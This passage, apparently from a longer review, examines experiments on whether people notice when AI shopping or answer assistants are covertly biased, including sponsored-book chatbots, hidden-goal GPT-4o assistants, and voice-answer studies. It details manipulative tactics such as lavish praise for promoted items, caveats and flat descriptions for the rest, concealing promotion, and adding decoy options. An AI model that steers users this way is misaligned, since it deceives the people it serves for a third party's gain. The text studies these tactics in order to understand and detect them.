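Each chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The model did not significantly affect how many people took a sponsored book.

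Afterwards the researchers asked whether participants had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes named the products they thought the system had favoured. A participant's detection score was the share of these products that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Correct, when they named products | Detection score |
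|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | 22.4% | about 12% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement | 26.8% | about 10% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chat, disclosure | 55.5% | at least 35% | at least 35% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealment | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The score is roughly the two columns before it multiplied together, which is how the approximate figures and lower limits in the table follow from the published ones. It therefore combines two different failures. In the persuasion group, nearly four people in five reported no bias, but those who did report it usually named the right books. Most of the people who failed had never suspected anything. Since 61% chose a sponsored book and only 22% reported bias, at least 39% must have chosen one and reported nothing. (About 20% would have chosen one by chance.)

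Readers who used the search page seem to have missed almost all of the promotion, but it also had little effect on their choices. They chose sponsored books 22.4% of the time, which is not significantly above the 20% expected from random choice. A few reported bias, but only 24% of the books they named were sponsored, hardly better than guessing. Putting a book first in the chatbot's row had a modest effect at most. Both groups mostly overlooked promotion that barely affected them, which is much less worrying than the result for persuasion.

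The experiment has no group with an unbiased system, so it can't supply a false-alarm rate. The placement groups may give a rough estimate, because about 11% of the people in them reported bias and they were poor at saying where it was. The measure d′ shows how well people tell biased assistants from unbiased ones. With 11% as the false-alarm rate, d′ is about 0.5 for persuasion and 0.2 for concealment, compared with about 2.1 for the fare-comparing users in the invented example.

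Concealment made the chatbot harder to notice but less effective. The share of people choosing sponsored books fell from 61.2% to 40.7%, so a company that wanted to stay hidden would lose about half of the increase over chance. It would still sell far more sponsored books than by placing them first.

### What the chatbot did to the other four books

The other books were always on screen, but the persuading chatbot described them less favourably than the sponsored ones. Salvi and colleagues used AI models, which they checked against human coders, to classify how the chatbots described each book. In the persuasion group, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average and 96 percentage points more likely to include enthusiastic language than descriptions of the other books. The chatbot was also more likely to attach caveats to the other books (by 55 points) or to give them a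 flat description that read like a genre label (by 42 points). Outright false claims in favour of a sponsored book were rare.

Shoppers chose sponsored books more often in conversations with more of the caveats and flat descriptions, which predicted those choices better than the praise did. This doesn't prove that the caveats and flat descriptions caused the choices, since the chatbot picked its tactics during the conversation and may have used these on people who were easier to persuade. Still, a shopper who saw five books on the screen would have overestimated how much of a comparison she was getting, because the chatbot had argued for one and said almost nothing useful about the other four.

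This kind of omission leaves every option on the list. Someone who suspected the chatbot of hiding books could have searched the catalogue and found nothing wrong, because the five books were the best matches for the request the chatbot had sent.

### Choices that survived the truth

Participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, and the differences between groups were not significant. Salvi and colleagues then told everyone which books had been sponsored and let them decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups whose chatbot tried to persuade them, by 3.2 points in the chat placement group and by an insignificant 1.2 points in the search group.

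Most people who had wanted their book still wanted it after learning how the chatbot had sold it to them. The researchers take this as a sign of genuine conviction. It may also mean that the steering hadn't left them much worse off, since the sponsored books were random picks from good matches. In that case, the readers had little or no loss to notice, even though the chatbot plainly had an aim besides helping them.

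The figures also suggest that people didn't care much about the books. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet about two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book, and they chose before they learned about the sponsorship. People who value a book at less than $1 have little reason to watch a chatbot closely. The researchers also asked them not to look the books up online, which ruled out the most obvious independent check. A person spending $2,000 of her own money with a search engine open might well be better at noticing the bias.

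The experiment also cannot show whether people notice more with a list than with a single pick, because every group saw several options. The search page showed ten books at a time and the chatbot five, and the two placement groups had almost the same detection scores. But those groups also used different interfaces, and both scores were close to zero.

### When the best option is on the list

A harder test of lists is to show people every option, including the best one, before a biased assistant talks to them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, did this with 233 people. Each scenario had four options, one good and three harmful. In one shopping scenario, the harmful options were a product that looked like a scam, one over the user's budget, and one with a low initial price but expensive subscription fees. The options had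 no brand names and appeared in random order. Participants rated all four, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

The assistant was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Some participants got a version instructed to help them. Others got a version with a hidden goal, under which it earned 100 points for moving the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two and none for the good one. A third group got a version with the same goal and a list of psychological tactics. All three versions had information about the participant's personality.

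In the shopping scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases when the assistant had a hidden goal and 59.6% when it also had added tactics. With the helpful assistant, the figure was 28.3% according to the paper's results and 35.8% according to its abstract, but the gap is large either way. People moved to the good option in 31.7% of cases with the helpful assistant and about 5% with each of the other two. The assistants couldn't hide options or change their order, so the difference must have come from the conversation.

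This shows that a complete list may not protect people if a biased assistant explains it to them. But the scenarios were hypothetical, and people may defer more readily to an assistant when choosing a fitness tracker for an imaginary customer than when buying one for themselves. Harmful advice can also come from ordinary error, since people who used the helpful assistant still moved to worse options quite often.

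Sabour and colleagues didn't ask people whether the assistant had a hidden motive, but some brought it up in their feedback. In the shopping scenarios, 13.2% did so when the assistant had a hidden goal and 28.9% when it also used the added tactics, while nobody did with the helpful assistant. These suspicions were rare but well-founded, at least among the roughly 39 people in each group. The tactics seem to have drawn more suspicion without making the assistant more persuasive. In scenarios about emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend, the figures were 8.1% and 9.7%, against 2.5% for the helpful assistant, and the differences weren't significant.

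Most people rated the biased assistants as helpful, and the researchers also conclude from this that those people were unaware of the manipulation. But the ratings are weaker evidence than the spontaneous comments, because someone can notice the manipulation and still find the assistant helpful.

### People who notice and follow anyway

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants discussed two products with a shopping assistant built on GPT-4. The assistant had instructions to steer them towards one of the products without lying. Afterwards, 61% of participants said it had tried to influence them and 39% said it hadn't. The steering worked on both groups, but more strongly on those who hadn't noticed it. About 36% of people would have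 made a different choice if the assistant had favoured the other product.

The 61% who noticed the bias is nearly three times the share of bookshop users who said the persuading chatbot was biased. The shorter list may have helped, because an assistant that keeps returning to one of only two products is fairly easy to notice. In the bookshop, each request brought up five new books and the chatbot promoted a different one, so users never saw it push the same title repeatedly. But the two experiments also used different models and questions. And since Werner and colleagues gave everyone a biased assistant, some of the 61% might have called an unbiased one biased too.

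This result goes against the simplest version of the narrowing hypothesis, in which users always notice less when they have fewer options. What users can compare may matter more than how many options they have. A user with two products can watch how the assistant treats each one throughout a conversation, which is hard to do with a catalogue of thousands.

Many of the people who noticed the assistant's bias still took its advice, so noticing bias doesn't necessarily protect users from it. Taking the advice isn't always foolish, because a biased assistant may give accurate information, and a shopper may accept a sales pitch because she likes the product.

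### Omission, order and decoys

An assistant can bias a list without being told to. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal studied how conversational recommenders affect what people spend. They write on ProMarket, a website of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that they gave 265 people €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. One group used standard online search. The others got help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them to more expensive products within the budget.

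All three groups with AI help spent more than the search group, and the group with the steering version spent over €1 more on average. The products had similar Amazon ratings in every group, so the shoppers who spent more don't seem to have got better quality. Ratings are a crude measure, though, and some people may like a well-known brand. The shoppers with AI help also reported less trust and found the task harder than those using search, but according to Zac and Gal they didn't detect manipulation.

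Zac and Gal give two reasons for the higher spending. The steering version used slightly warmer language, like the persuading chatbots in the bookshop. The recommenders also drew attention to established brands, whereas Amazon's own search tends to favour best-sellers. A shopper can't easily notice this second effect. Every shirt on her list may be a reasonable suggestion, and she can't see from the screen that a different system would have shown her cheaper ones. The traveller who saw three fares, but not the best one, was in the same position.

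Neither ChatGPT nor Gemini had instructions to raise prices. Their preference for established brands could come from their training text, which probably mentions famous brands more often. If more capable models stopped favoring these brands, lack of skill would be a better explanation than misalignment.

The order of a list can also favour an option. Werner and colleagues note that a biased ranking is less obvious than an advertisement because it doesn't look like one. Order alone made little difference in the bookshop, but people there were choosing among a handful of books they could easily look through. Position should matter more in a list of forty flights, where a traveller might never reach the cheap one on the third page. She can catch this just by sorting the list by price, if the assistant lets her.

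Sorting the list doesn't remove a decoy, which is an option included to make another one look better. Suppose a traveller is undecided between a $340 flight with one stop and a $410 direct flight, and the assistant earns more from the direct one. It could add a second direct flight that costs $450 and leaves at five in the morning. Few people would want that flight, but it makes the $410 one look like good value. Hsee and colleagues review preference reversals which show that people's preferences often depend on what they compare an option with.

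All three flights are real, and the assistant has described them accurately. It has also lengthened the list, which would normally seem helpful. To detect the decoy, the user would have to ask why the assistant had included a flight that was worse than another in every way, and there is always a possible innocent explanation, such as that she had asked for direct flights.

### Labels and warnings

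A "Sponsored" label tells the user which option somebody has paid for, but in the bookshop, labels and a warning did not significantly reduce the share of people choosing sponsored books (61.2% without them, 55.5% with them). The chatbot used nearly the same tactics as it did without the labels, and sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

The disclosure group's detection score of 35.1% is odd, because anyone could have named the sponsored books by reading the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have noticed the labels without connecting them with the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought that openly labelled promotion didn't count as bias. If so, the score undercounts the people who knew about the promotion. The comparison is also weaker because the researchers recruited the persuasion group in January 2026 and the disclosure group in February, rather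 than randomly assigning people to the two.

Labels also apply to products, but much of the steering was in what the chatbot wrote about the unsponsored books. A reader who sees a label on one novel can't tell from it that the lukewarm description of another is part of the same promotion. Werner and colleagues similarly regard marking advertisements in conversations as the easier problem for regulators and implicit steering as the harder one.

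A general warning that an assistant may be biased gives users even less information. It might make them better at recognising bias, or merely more suspicious of every assistant. Suppose 22% of users suspect a biased assistant and 11% suspect an honest one, and a warning raises these figures to 40% and 25%. Users' ability to tell the two apart, measured by d′, would fall slightly, from about 0.45 to 0.42. But in a study that tested only biased assistants, the warning would appear to nearly double detection.

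Truthful labels have one advantage over warnings, which is that they create a record. A traveller whose receipts carry these labels can count how often fares that pay a commission appear, without needing to recognise the steering in any single conversation.

### Trusting the list or looking beyond it

A list can help a user if she has good reason to trust how the assistant composed it, or if she can compare it with something the assistant didn't choose. Otherwise, if the assistant is biased, the list contains only the evidence it selected for her.

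Users have to trust the assistant's descriptions of the options as well as its selection. The bookshop's catalogue search selected the books fairly, apart from putting the sponsored one first, but the persuading chatbot then described them unfairly. When the chatbot used the original descriptions, people chose sponsored books only 26.8% of the time. Sellers' own descriptions can also mislead, but the assistant hasn't written them to favour one option over the others.

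Being able to look elsewhere helps only if people do it. Zac and Gal's shoppers could choose from Amazon's enormous selection of clothes and keep whatever they saved, but they still spent more with an AI's help. They could have found a cheaper shirt, but many of them evidently didn't. The participants in the bookshop had agreed not to look elsewhere, so their low detection scores are weak evidence of what they could have found out.

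Users can check a list of options against other sources more easily when the assistant states the rule it used to choose them. If it says "Here are the three cheapest direct flights that week", a traveller can disprove the claim by finding a cheaper direct flight on another site, whereas "Here are three great flights" would be hard to disprove whatever she found. The error might be an honest mistake, such as a fare that changed a minute earlier, so she would need more examples before accusing the assistant of bias. But she can check the claim in a few minutes, without knowing every available flight or guessing how much commission anyone earns.

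## Do people notice less when they get one suggestion or one answer?

A traveller who gets only one suggestion has to find other flights herself and then compare them fairly with the suggested one. Some of the most detailed evidence on how people do this comes from airline pilots, who know a lot about routes and have good reason to be careful.

### Thirty pilots and a poor route

Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, tested three versions of a computer program for rerouting flights around bad weather. Thirty commercial pilots took part, ten for each version. With the first version, a pilot sketched routes on a map, one waypoint at a time, and the program filled in the altitudes, fuel use and arrival time. The second version added a tool for setting limits, such as no turbulence, and finding the shortest route within them.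 The third had both tools and also displayed a suggested route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. All three gave access to the same weather data, and pilots who got a suggestion were free to ignore it and sketch their own route. (Layton, Smith and McCoy published a journal version in 1994, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for en-route flight planning*.)

The pilots thought aloud as they worked. In the first of four cases, a flight from Portland to the Chicago area had to avoid a line of thunderstorms, and the program's route to the north was reasonable. Six of the ten pilots who could only sketch routes examined several in detail, compared with one pilot in each of the other two groups.

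Sketching also changed what the pilots thought about. Those who sketched had to choose every waypoint, and at one of them they could see that the shortest way onward passed close to the storm's forecast position. This led them to consider that the forecast might be wrong, and six took a wider detour. Most pilots in the other groups looked at the program's route on a map of the whole country and decided it was fine.

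This did no harm in the first case, but in the third case following the program's default suggestion was risky. The flight was from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with thunderstorms scattered over a large area. Because the program treated the forecast as certain, it suggested an eastern route between two severe storms in Texas that could easily have grown together. A route to the west was safer.

| Version of the program | Took the poor eastern route | Examined more than one direction in detail |
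|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Sketching and limits | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Sketching, limits and an automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Smith and colleagues emphasise that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, which was four pilots instead of one. These counts alone are weak evidence, because with groups of ten, a gap at least that large would turn up about 30% of the time even if the design made no difference.

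The pilots' comments while deciding are more informative. Nine of the ten pilots who got a suggestion also explored another direction, so a failure to look at alternatives doesn't explain their choices. Several worked out the western route, saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then went back to the eastern route, apparently without considering how the storms beside it might develop. One pilot who did this told the researchers afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

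The suggestion had become the default, and an alternative had to beat it on every point. A traveller could make the same mistake. Suppose she finds a cheaper flight than the one her assistant picked but rejects it because of its 50-minute connection, without checking the connection on the assistant's flight. She can't learn much about the assistant from that comparison.

Pilots could also choose the worse route without a suggestion. The one sketching pilot who took the eastern route chose each waypoint to avoid the nearest storm and never compared the whole route with a western one. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better.

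In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) gave 32 professional pilots a tool for choosing where to land when a flight can't reach its destination. One version recommended up to three airports after an emergency began. Another made no recommendations but pointed out possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight. These hints helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, and pilots decided faster when they had both the hints and the recommendations.

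Neither experiment involved a misaligned machine. The flight-planning program suggested a bad route because it was not capable enough, and nobody asked the pilots whether they thought it favoured certain routes. The results show how a ready suggestion affects people's search for alternatives, and that search is one step towards noticing misalignment.

### When the suggestion was better than the pilots' own ideas

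The second case had the opposite result. A flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago, had to go north or south around a line of storms. The two detours were almost the same length, but the northern one had tailwinds and the southern one headwinds. The program suggested going north. All ten pilots who got the automatic suggestion went north, as did nine of the ten who could set limits. Four of the ten who could only sketch went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the sketching pilots had never opened the display that showed the winds.

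In the third case, one pilot in the sketching group flew around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route required. People who have to find every option themselves can overlook good ones and end up worse off, even though nobody is influencing their choice.

Whether suggestions help overall depends on how often they are bad and how much harm a bad one does. Compared with sketching alone, the automatic suggestion raised the share of pilots choosing the route between the storms by 30 percentage points when it was bad, and cut the share choosing the slower route by 40 points when it was good. If flying between the storms is 20 times as bad as flying the slower route, the suggestions would do more harm than good if over 6% of them were bad. With so few pilots, this is only a rough illustration, but it shows why an assistant that is nearly always right can still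 be harmful overall when its rare mistakes are serious.

In the fourth case, pilots could reasonably fly on either side of an isolated storm. The northern route saved about 2% of the fuel, while the southern one was safer if the storm moved. Seven of the ten pilots who got the automatic suggestion took the suggested northern route, compared with five in each of the other groups. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

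Medical providers have also done well with suggestions. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 providers a series of simulated emergencies and asked whether each patient needed a life-saving intervention, such as a blood transfusion. The providers made more correct decisions with an AI's summary and recommendation than with no AI, even though the recommendation was sometimes wrong. With the summary alone, their decisions were neither significantly better than with no AI nor significantly worse than with both the summary and the recommendation.

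The timing may explain why these recommendations did so little damage. They appeared at the end of each case, when many providers had already formed a view, and some used them to check their own decision. The pilots, by contrast, saw the program's route from the start. Someone who chooses a flight before seeing the assistant's pick can compare the two, which is much harder for someone who sees the pick first.

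### One spoken answer and a series of them

Voice assistants are an extreme case of narrowing, because they usually give a single short answer. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people notice when such an answer is biased. In the third experiment, 1,138 American voters read short, neutral biographies of Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, rivals in Australia's 2019 election whom hardly any of them had heard of, and said which man they would vote for. They then clicked on one, four or six questions from a list of ten and heard the answers from an imitation of Amazon's Alexa.

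About two thirds of the participants heard answers that favoured one candidate. The researchers used nearly the same answers whichever man they favoured, and swapped the names. The favoured candidate wanted a stronger relationship with the United States, for example, while his opponent wanted more trade with Russia and China. In some groups, the answer to the second question favoured the other candidate. Afterwards everyone chose a candidate again.

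| Answers heard | Reported bias | Increase in votes for the favoured candidate |
|---|---|---|
| One, biased | 4.9% | 43.8% |
| Four, all biased the same way | 23.5% | 59.5% |
| Four, the second biased the other way | 5.1% | 59.2% |
| Six, all biased the same way | 40.7% | 65.8% |
| Six, the second biased the other way | 7.1% | 50.0% |

An increase of 43.8% means that if 50 people in 100 supported a candidate at first, about 72 did after hearing a single answer in his favour. The participants had almost no prior opinion and voted again within minutes, so the effect on a real election would probably be much smaller. But the experiment clearly shows how noticing changed with the number of answers.

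Hardly anyone reported bias after one answer. People had nothing to compare it with, and a statement that one politician wants closer ties with the United States is unremarkable on its own. After six answers favouring the same candidate, two people in five reported bias. They still had no outside information about the candidates, but they could compare the answers and see that every one favoured him.

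More answers also mean more chances to notice something odd in any one of them. If each answer independently had a 4.9% chance of raising suspicion, about 18% of people would report bias after four answers and 26% after six. The actual figures were higher, especially after six, which suggests people were responding to the pattern across answers. This evidence is tentative because the 4.9% comes from just seven people.

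A single contrary answer made people much less likely to report bias. People who heard four answers, one of them reversed, still heard three biased ones. By the same calculation, about 14% of them should have reported bias, but only 5.1% did. With six answers, the calculation predicts 22%, but 7.1% reported bias. So the contrary answer seems to have done more than remove one opportunity to notice the bias, perhaps because it made the other answers look like parts of a balanced set.

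In the groups that heard four answers, the favoured candidate gained about as many votes with the contrary answer as without it. With six answers he gained less, but still a great deal. A company could therefore steer people most of the time and be much harder to detect than one that always did.

A traveller can look for a pattern across six tickets, just as someone else might across six answers. If her assistant books the same airline every time, she may start to wonder why, even if she has never looked up another fare. One early booking with a rival airline might be enough to keep her from wondering. An occasional fair booking can therefore mislead her if she judges the assistant by its apparent habits instead of comparing fares.

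A consistent pattern doesn't prove bias either. One airline may really be the cheapest on her route, and one politician may have the more appealing policy on six questions. Epstein and colleagues gave control groups balanced answers but report only how those groups voted, so we don't know how often people in them wrongly suspected bias.

### What "reported bias" means here

Epstein and colleagues asked participants whether anything about the questions and answers had "bothered" them, and those who said yes could explain why in their own words. In the experiments on search results, the researchers searched these comments for words like "bias", "skewed" or "slanted". They didn't ask about bias directly because leading questions tend to produce predictable and often invalid answers.

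This precaution is sensible and probably keeps false alarms low. In the second experiment, none of the 58 people who saw only balanced search results reported bias. But the precaution also misses people who noticed the bias and didn't mind it, or didn't bother to write about it, so the true share who noticed could be well above 4.9%.

In the bookshop experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, participants answered a direct yes-or-no question about bias. Comparing the 22% who reported bias in the persuasion group with Epstein's 4.9% can't show whether people notice bias more often with five books than with one answer, because a direct question would probably have raised the number in either experiment. The comparison between one, four and six spoken answers is much more reliable, since everyone in it got the same question.

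The assistant also played only scripted answers, so a listener who wondered about the other candidate's side of the story couldn't ask. Today's assistants will usually answer such a question, which lets a suspicious user get a comparison. But the follow-up answer comes from the same assistant, and a user who isn't suspicious has no reason to ask for it.

### A single answer compared with a page of results

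Epstein and colleagues also tested search results, which allows a rough comparison between a list and a single answer. In the first experiment, people had up to 15 minutes to research two other Australian candidates, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, with a search engine that put pages favouring one of them nearer the top. Of those who saw only the ranked results, 19.7% reported bias in reply to the same kind of open question, four times the rate for one spoken answer.

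This is what the narrowing hypothesis predicts, but the searches and spoken answers differed in other ways. People who searched could read whole articles and spent about four minutes on average, while a spoken answer lasted a few seconds. A list of thirty links also contains far more biased material than two sentences. Some of the difference in noticing may be due to how much material people saw.

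The second experiment came closer to testing whether people use a comparison when they have one. It put a box with a strongly biased answer above search results that favoured the two candidates equally, so anyone who read a few results could have found good arguments for the other side. People who saw the box opened between three and four results on average, about as many as those who saw no box. Even so, votes for the candidate the box favoured rose by 38.6%, and most people didn't report bias (Epstein and colleagues give both 12.5% and 19.3% for the share who did).

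Noticing the bias also protected people unevenly. In the group that heard four spoken answers biased the same way, the favoured candidate gained 22% among people who reported bias and 75% among those who didn't. In the group that heard six, the gains were nearly the same, at 63% and 67%. The gap in the four-answer group may be partly misleading, because people who already disliked the favoured candidate may have been more likely to report bias.

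### Bias that shows within one answer

Users can sometimes notice bias in a single answer. Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024), in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, showed online workers one answer to each of ten questions and asked them to rate it. In one study, some answers contained factual errors or had a missing or invalid source. In another, some answers covered several viewpoints unequally or left some out. For example, an answer about how the Watergate scandal affected President Nixon's legacy mentioned his achievements but discussed only the damage in detail.

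The workers failed to recognise the factual errors, and a missing or invalid source did not make them less confident in an answer. They recognised one-sided or incomplete answers more easily. Some of the answers were balanced, so the ratings don't just reflect general suspicion.

The difference makes sense because a reader has to know where a wine comes from to recognise a false statement about its origin, but she only has to read an essay to see that it spends five sentences on one side and half a sentence on the other. A long answer about a controversial subject lets her compare how it treats each side, while "Take the $470 flight" gives her nothing to compare. The number of answers is therefore a crude measure of what a user can compare.

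These results probably overstate how well users notice flaws. The researchers deliberately made the flaws easy to detect and asked the workers directly about balance. People who read an answer for their own purposes aren't prompted to check for balance.

### Several answers from the same AI

If a single answer gives people too little to compare, an assistant could give them several. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country had the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants guessed, read one, two or three passages generated with ChatGPT, and then answered again. Each passage named either the United Kingdom, which was correct, or Germany.

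Among people who had guessed right before reading only wrong passages, all three who read one passage switched to Germany, the wrong answer, as did all seven who read two and eight of the nine who read three. Reading more wrong passages did not visibly help people keep the right answer. When two passages were wrong and a third was correct, 11 of the 16 people who had guessed right switched. The correct passage seems to have helped some people keep their answer, although the numbers are small.

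Disagreement between the passages also made people less likely to correct a wrong guess. Among people who had guessed wrong, 36 of 38 switched to the right answer when every passage gave it, but only 27 of 38 did so when one of three passages disagreed. Conflict between the passages made people less willing to follow the majority, by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. So they were more cautious, but not clearly better at recognising when the AI had misled them. Two conflicting passages improved people's scores on a short comprehension test, once the researchers adjusted for how many of the passages were correct. Three passages had no such benefit, and some readers went with the answer that came up twice.

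Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, showed 19 people ten answers from GPT-4 to the same question. Seeing ten answers instead of one had no statistically significant effect on trust, which isn't surprising with so few people. In interviews, several participants said they had compared the answers, and some took agreement among the answers as a sign that the model was reliable.

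That inference can be badly wrong. One question was a puzzle about which of three women has an elder brother. In the puzzle, Keira is the oldest in her family, so she can't be the answer. But eight of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues print as an example began by naming her, so a majority vote would have chosen her.

Asking a question repeatedly can expose random errors, but a biased assistant may give ten answers that all favour the same hotel. A user who looks for disagreement would then find none and trust the assistant more. Ten answers help her detect bias only if at least one comes from a source that doesn't share it, or if the bias varies. Even variation can work against her, because people in Epstein's study took a contrary second answer as reassurance.

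### The experiment that is still missing

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied the number of options or answers while keeping the assistant's bias the same, and then measured whether people noticed the bias. The closest experiments also varied something else or measured something other than noticing.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, kept the AI's output fixed and changed how people received it. They asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Some got the AI's verdict, and others got evidence to explore without a verdict. The two groups were about equally accurate. But compared with people who had no AI, those who got a verdict needed less evidence to accept that a theme was present, while those who got only the evidence needed about as much.

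A recommendation had no significant effect on people's ability to tell real themes from false ones, as measured by d′, but it made them readier to say yes. Adding tools for exploring other interpretations didn't undo this shift, which was just as large among people who knew more about such puzzles. People also decided faster with a recommendation, taking about 29 seconds compared with 49 for those who explored the evidence without one. These results concern judgements about words, with an AI that made honest mistakes. They suggest that users might accept a single recommendation on weaker evidence, but not that users become worse at recognising a misaligned assistant.

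A cleaner test, which would be fairly easy to run, could show whether the number of options matters when the bias stays the same. Researchers could take a chatbot that promotes one hotel and randomly assign people to see that hotel alone, with two others or with nine others, described the same way each time. Half the people in each group would instead get a chatbot with no hotel to promote, to measure the false-alarm rate. Everyone would answer the same questions about bias, first an open one and then a direct one. Detecting a rise in reported bias from 5% to 15% would take about 140 people for each version of the biased chatbot.

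## Do people monitor less as machines take over more of the decision?

Nobody seems to have run that hotel experiment, but researchers in aviation and industrial control have studied a related problem for decades. They give people a machine that does part of a task, let it fail, and record who notices. Some have also varied how much the machine does, from only gathering information to choosing and acting, which leaves the operator little to do but watch.

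People are not very good at monitoring machines, an idea usually traced to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe the irony that an operator's skill and awareness decline as the system becomes more capable, so she is least ready to step in when it matters most.

### Where attention goes

The first experimental evidence of complacency came from a flight simulation on a personal computer. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly the simulation for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the researchers measured how well participants caught those. For some participants, the routine caught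 a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people whose routine performed consistently were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine's performance kept changing. Some of the consistent routines were consistently poor, so steadiness itself, and not just good performance, may have made people stop checking.

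When people only had to monitor the systems, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. When they had other work to do, they stopped looking for failures, though they could still recognise one. In terms of the narrowing hypothesis, they kept the ability but did not use it.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the studies that followed and concluded that attention explains most of the pattern. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. Users of AI assistants are at risk of complacency because people usually delegate a task in order to do something else, as when a traveller finishes a report while an assistant books her flight.

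A user may still be right to monitor less if the assistant makes fewer mistakes. Suppose one assistant gets 10% of bookings wrong and its user catches 80% of the bad ones. A better assistant gets 1% wrong, and its user, who has mostly stopped looking, catches 30%. Out of every 100 bookings, an average of 2 bad ones get past the first user and 0.7 get past the second.

This works because a more capable assistant makes fewer errors, but it may not be less misaligned. If both assistants also chose an option for its commission in one booking in ten, and the users caught these choices at the same rates as errors, the first user would miss two per hundred bookings and the second would miss seven.

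### Following advice against the evidence

Automation bias causes two kinds of mistake, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes for clinical work. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it, as when a traveller accepts the $470 flight with an advertisement for the $410 one in her inbox. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them to, as when the traveller never reads the refund terms because the assistant didn't mention them.

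Parasuraman and Manzey regard complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same attentional processes. The bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals. According to their review, neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong the bias can be. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious each one looked. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

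Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Both gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the help from correct ones. The radiologists were also using a pretend product that was wrong far more often than a hospital would probably tolerate.

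Unlike the traveller who is shown only one fare, the radiologists had the evidence they needed in the image in front of them. Even so, the less experienced ones gave the wrong rating most of the time when the suggestion was wrong. Experienced radiologists were roughly twice as likely to resist a wrong suggestion, but they were still much less accurate than usual.

Doctors seem to make similar mistakes with language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised study in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a state-of-the-art model gave them wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident answers could make the bias worse than it was with older machines, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

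### What eighteen experiments found

These experiments show that people can stop checking a machine. Testing whether they check less when it does more requires comparing machines that do different amounts of the work. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a 2014 meta-analysis in which several of them pooled 18 such experiments. "DOA" is the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task, from gathering information to acting, the machine does. The "lumberjack effect" is the prediction that a higher degree of automation improves results while the machine works and worsens them when it fails, named after the saying about trees that the higher they are, the harder they fall.

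The meta-analysis ranked automation using four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Other things being equal, a machine ranked higher if it automated a later function, more functions, or a function more fully. Doing everything by hand always ranked zero. A site that collects fares would therefore rank below one that also scores them, and both would rank below one that picks a flight.

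This method can't rank two products by degree of automation when one does more of an early function and the other does a little of a later one. For example, it couldn't rank Google's AI Mode, which searches extensively but leaves the purchase to the user, against a simple tool that buys one item when its price drops.

For each experiment, the researchers then ranked the results, treating two designs as tied if they didn't differ significantly. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau, which compares the designs in pairs:

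τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / √(pairs not tied on automation × pairs not tied on results)

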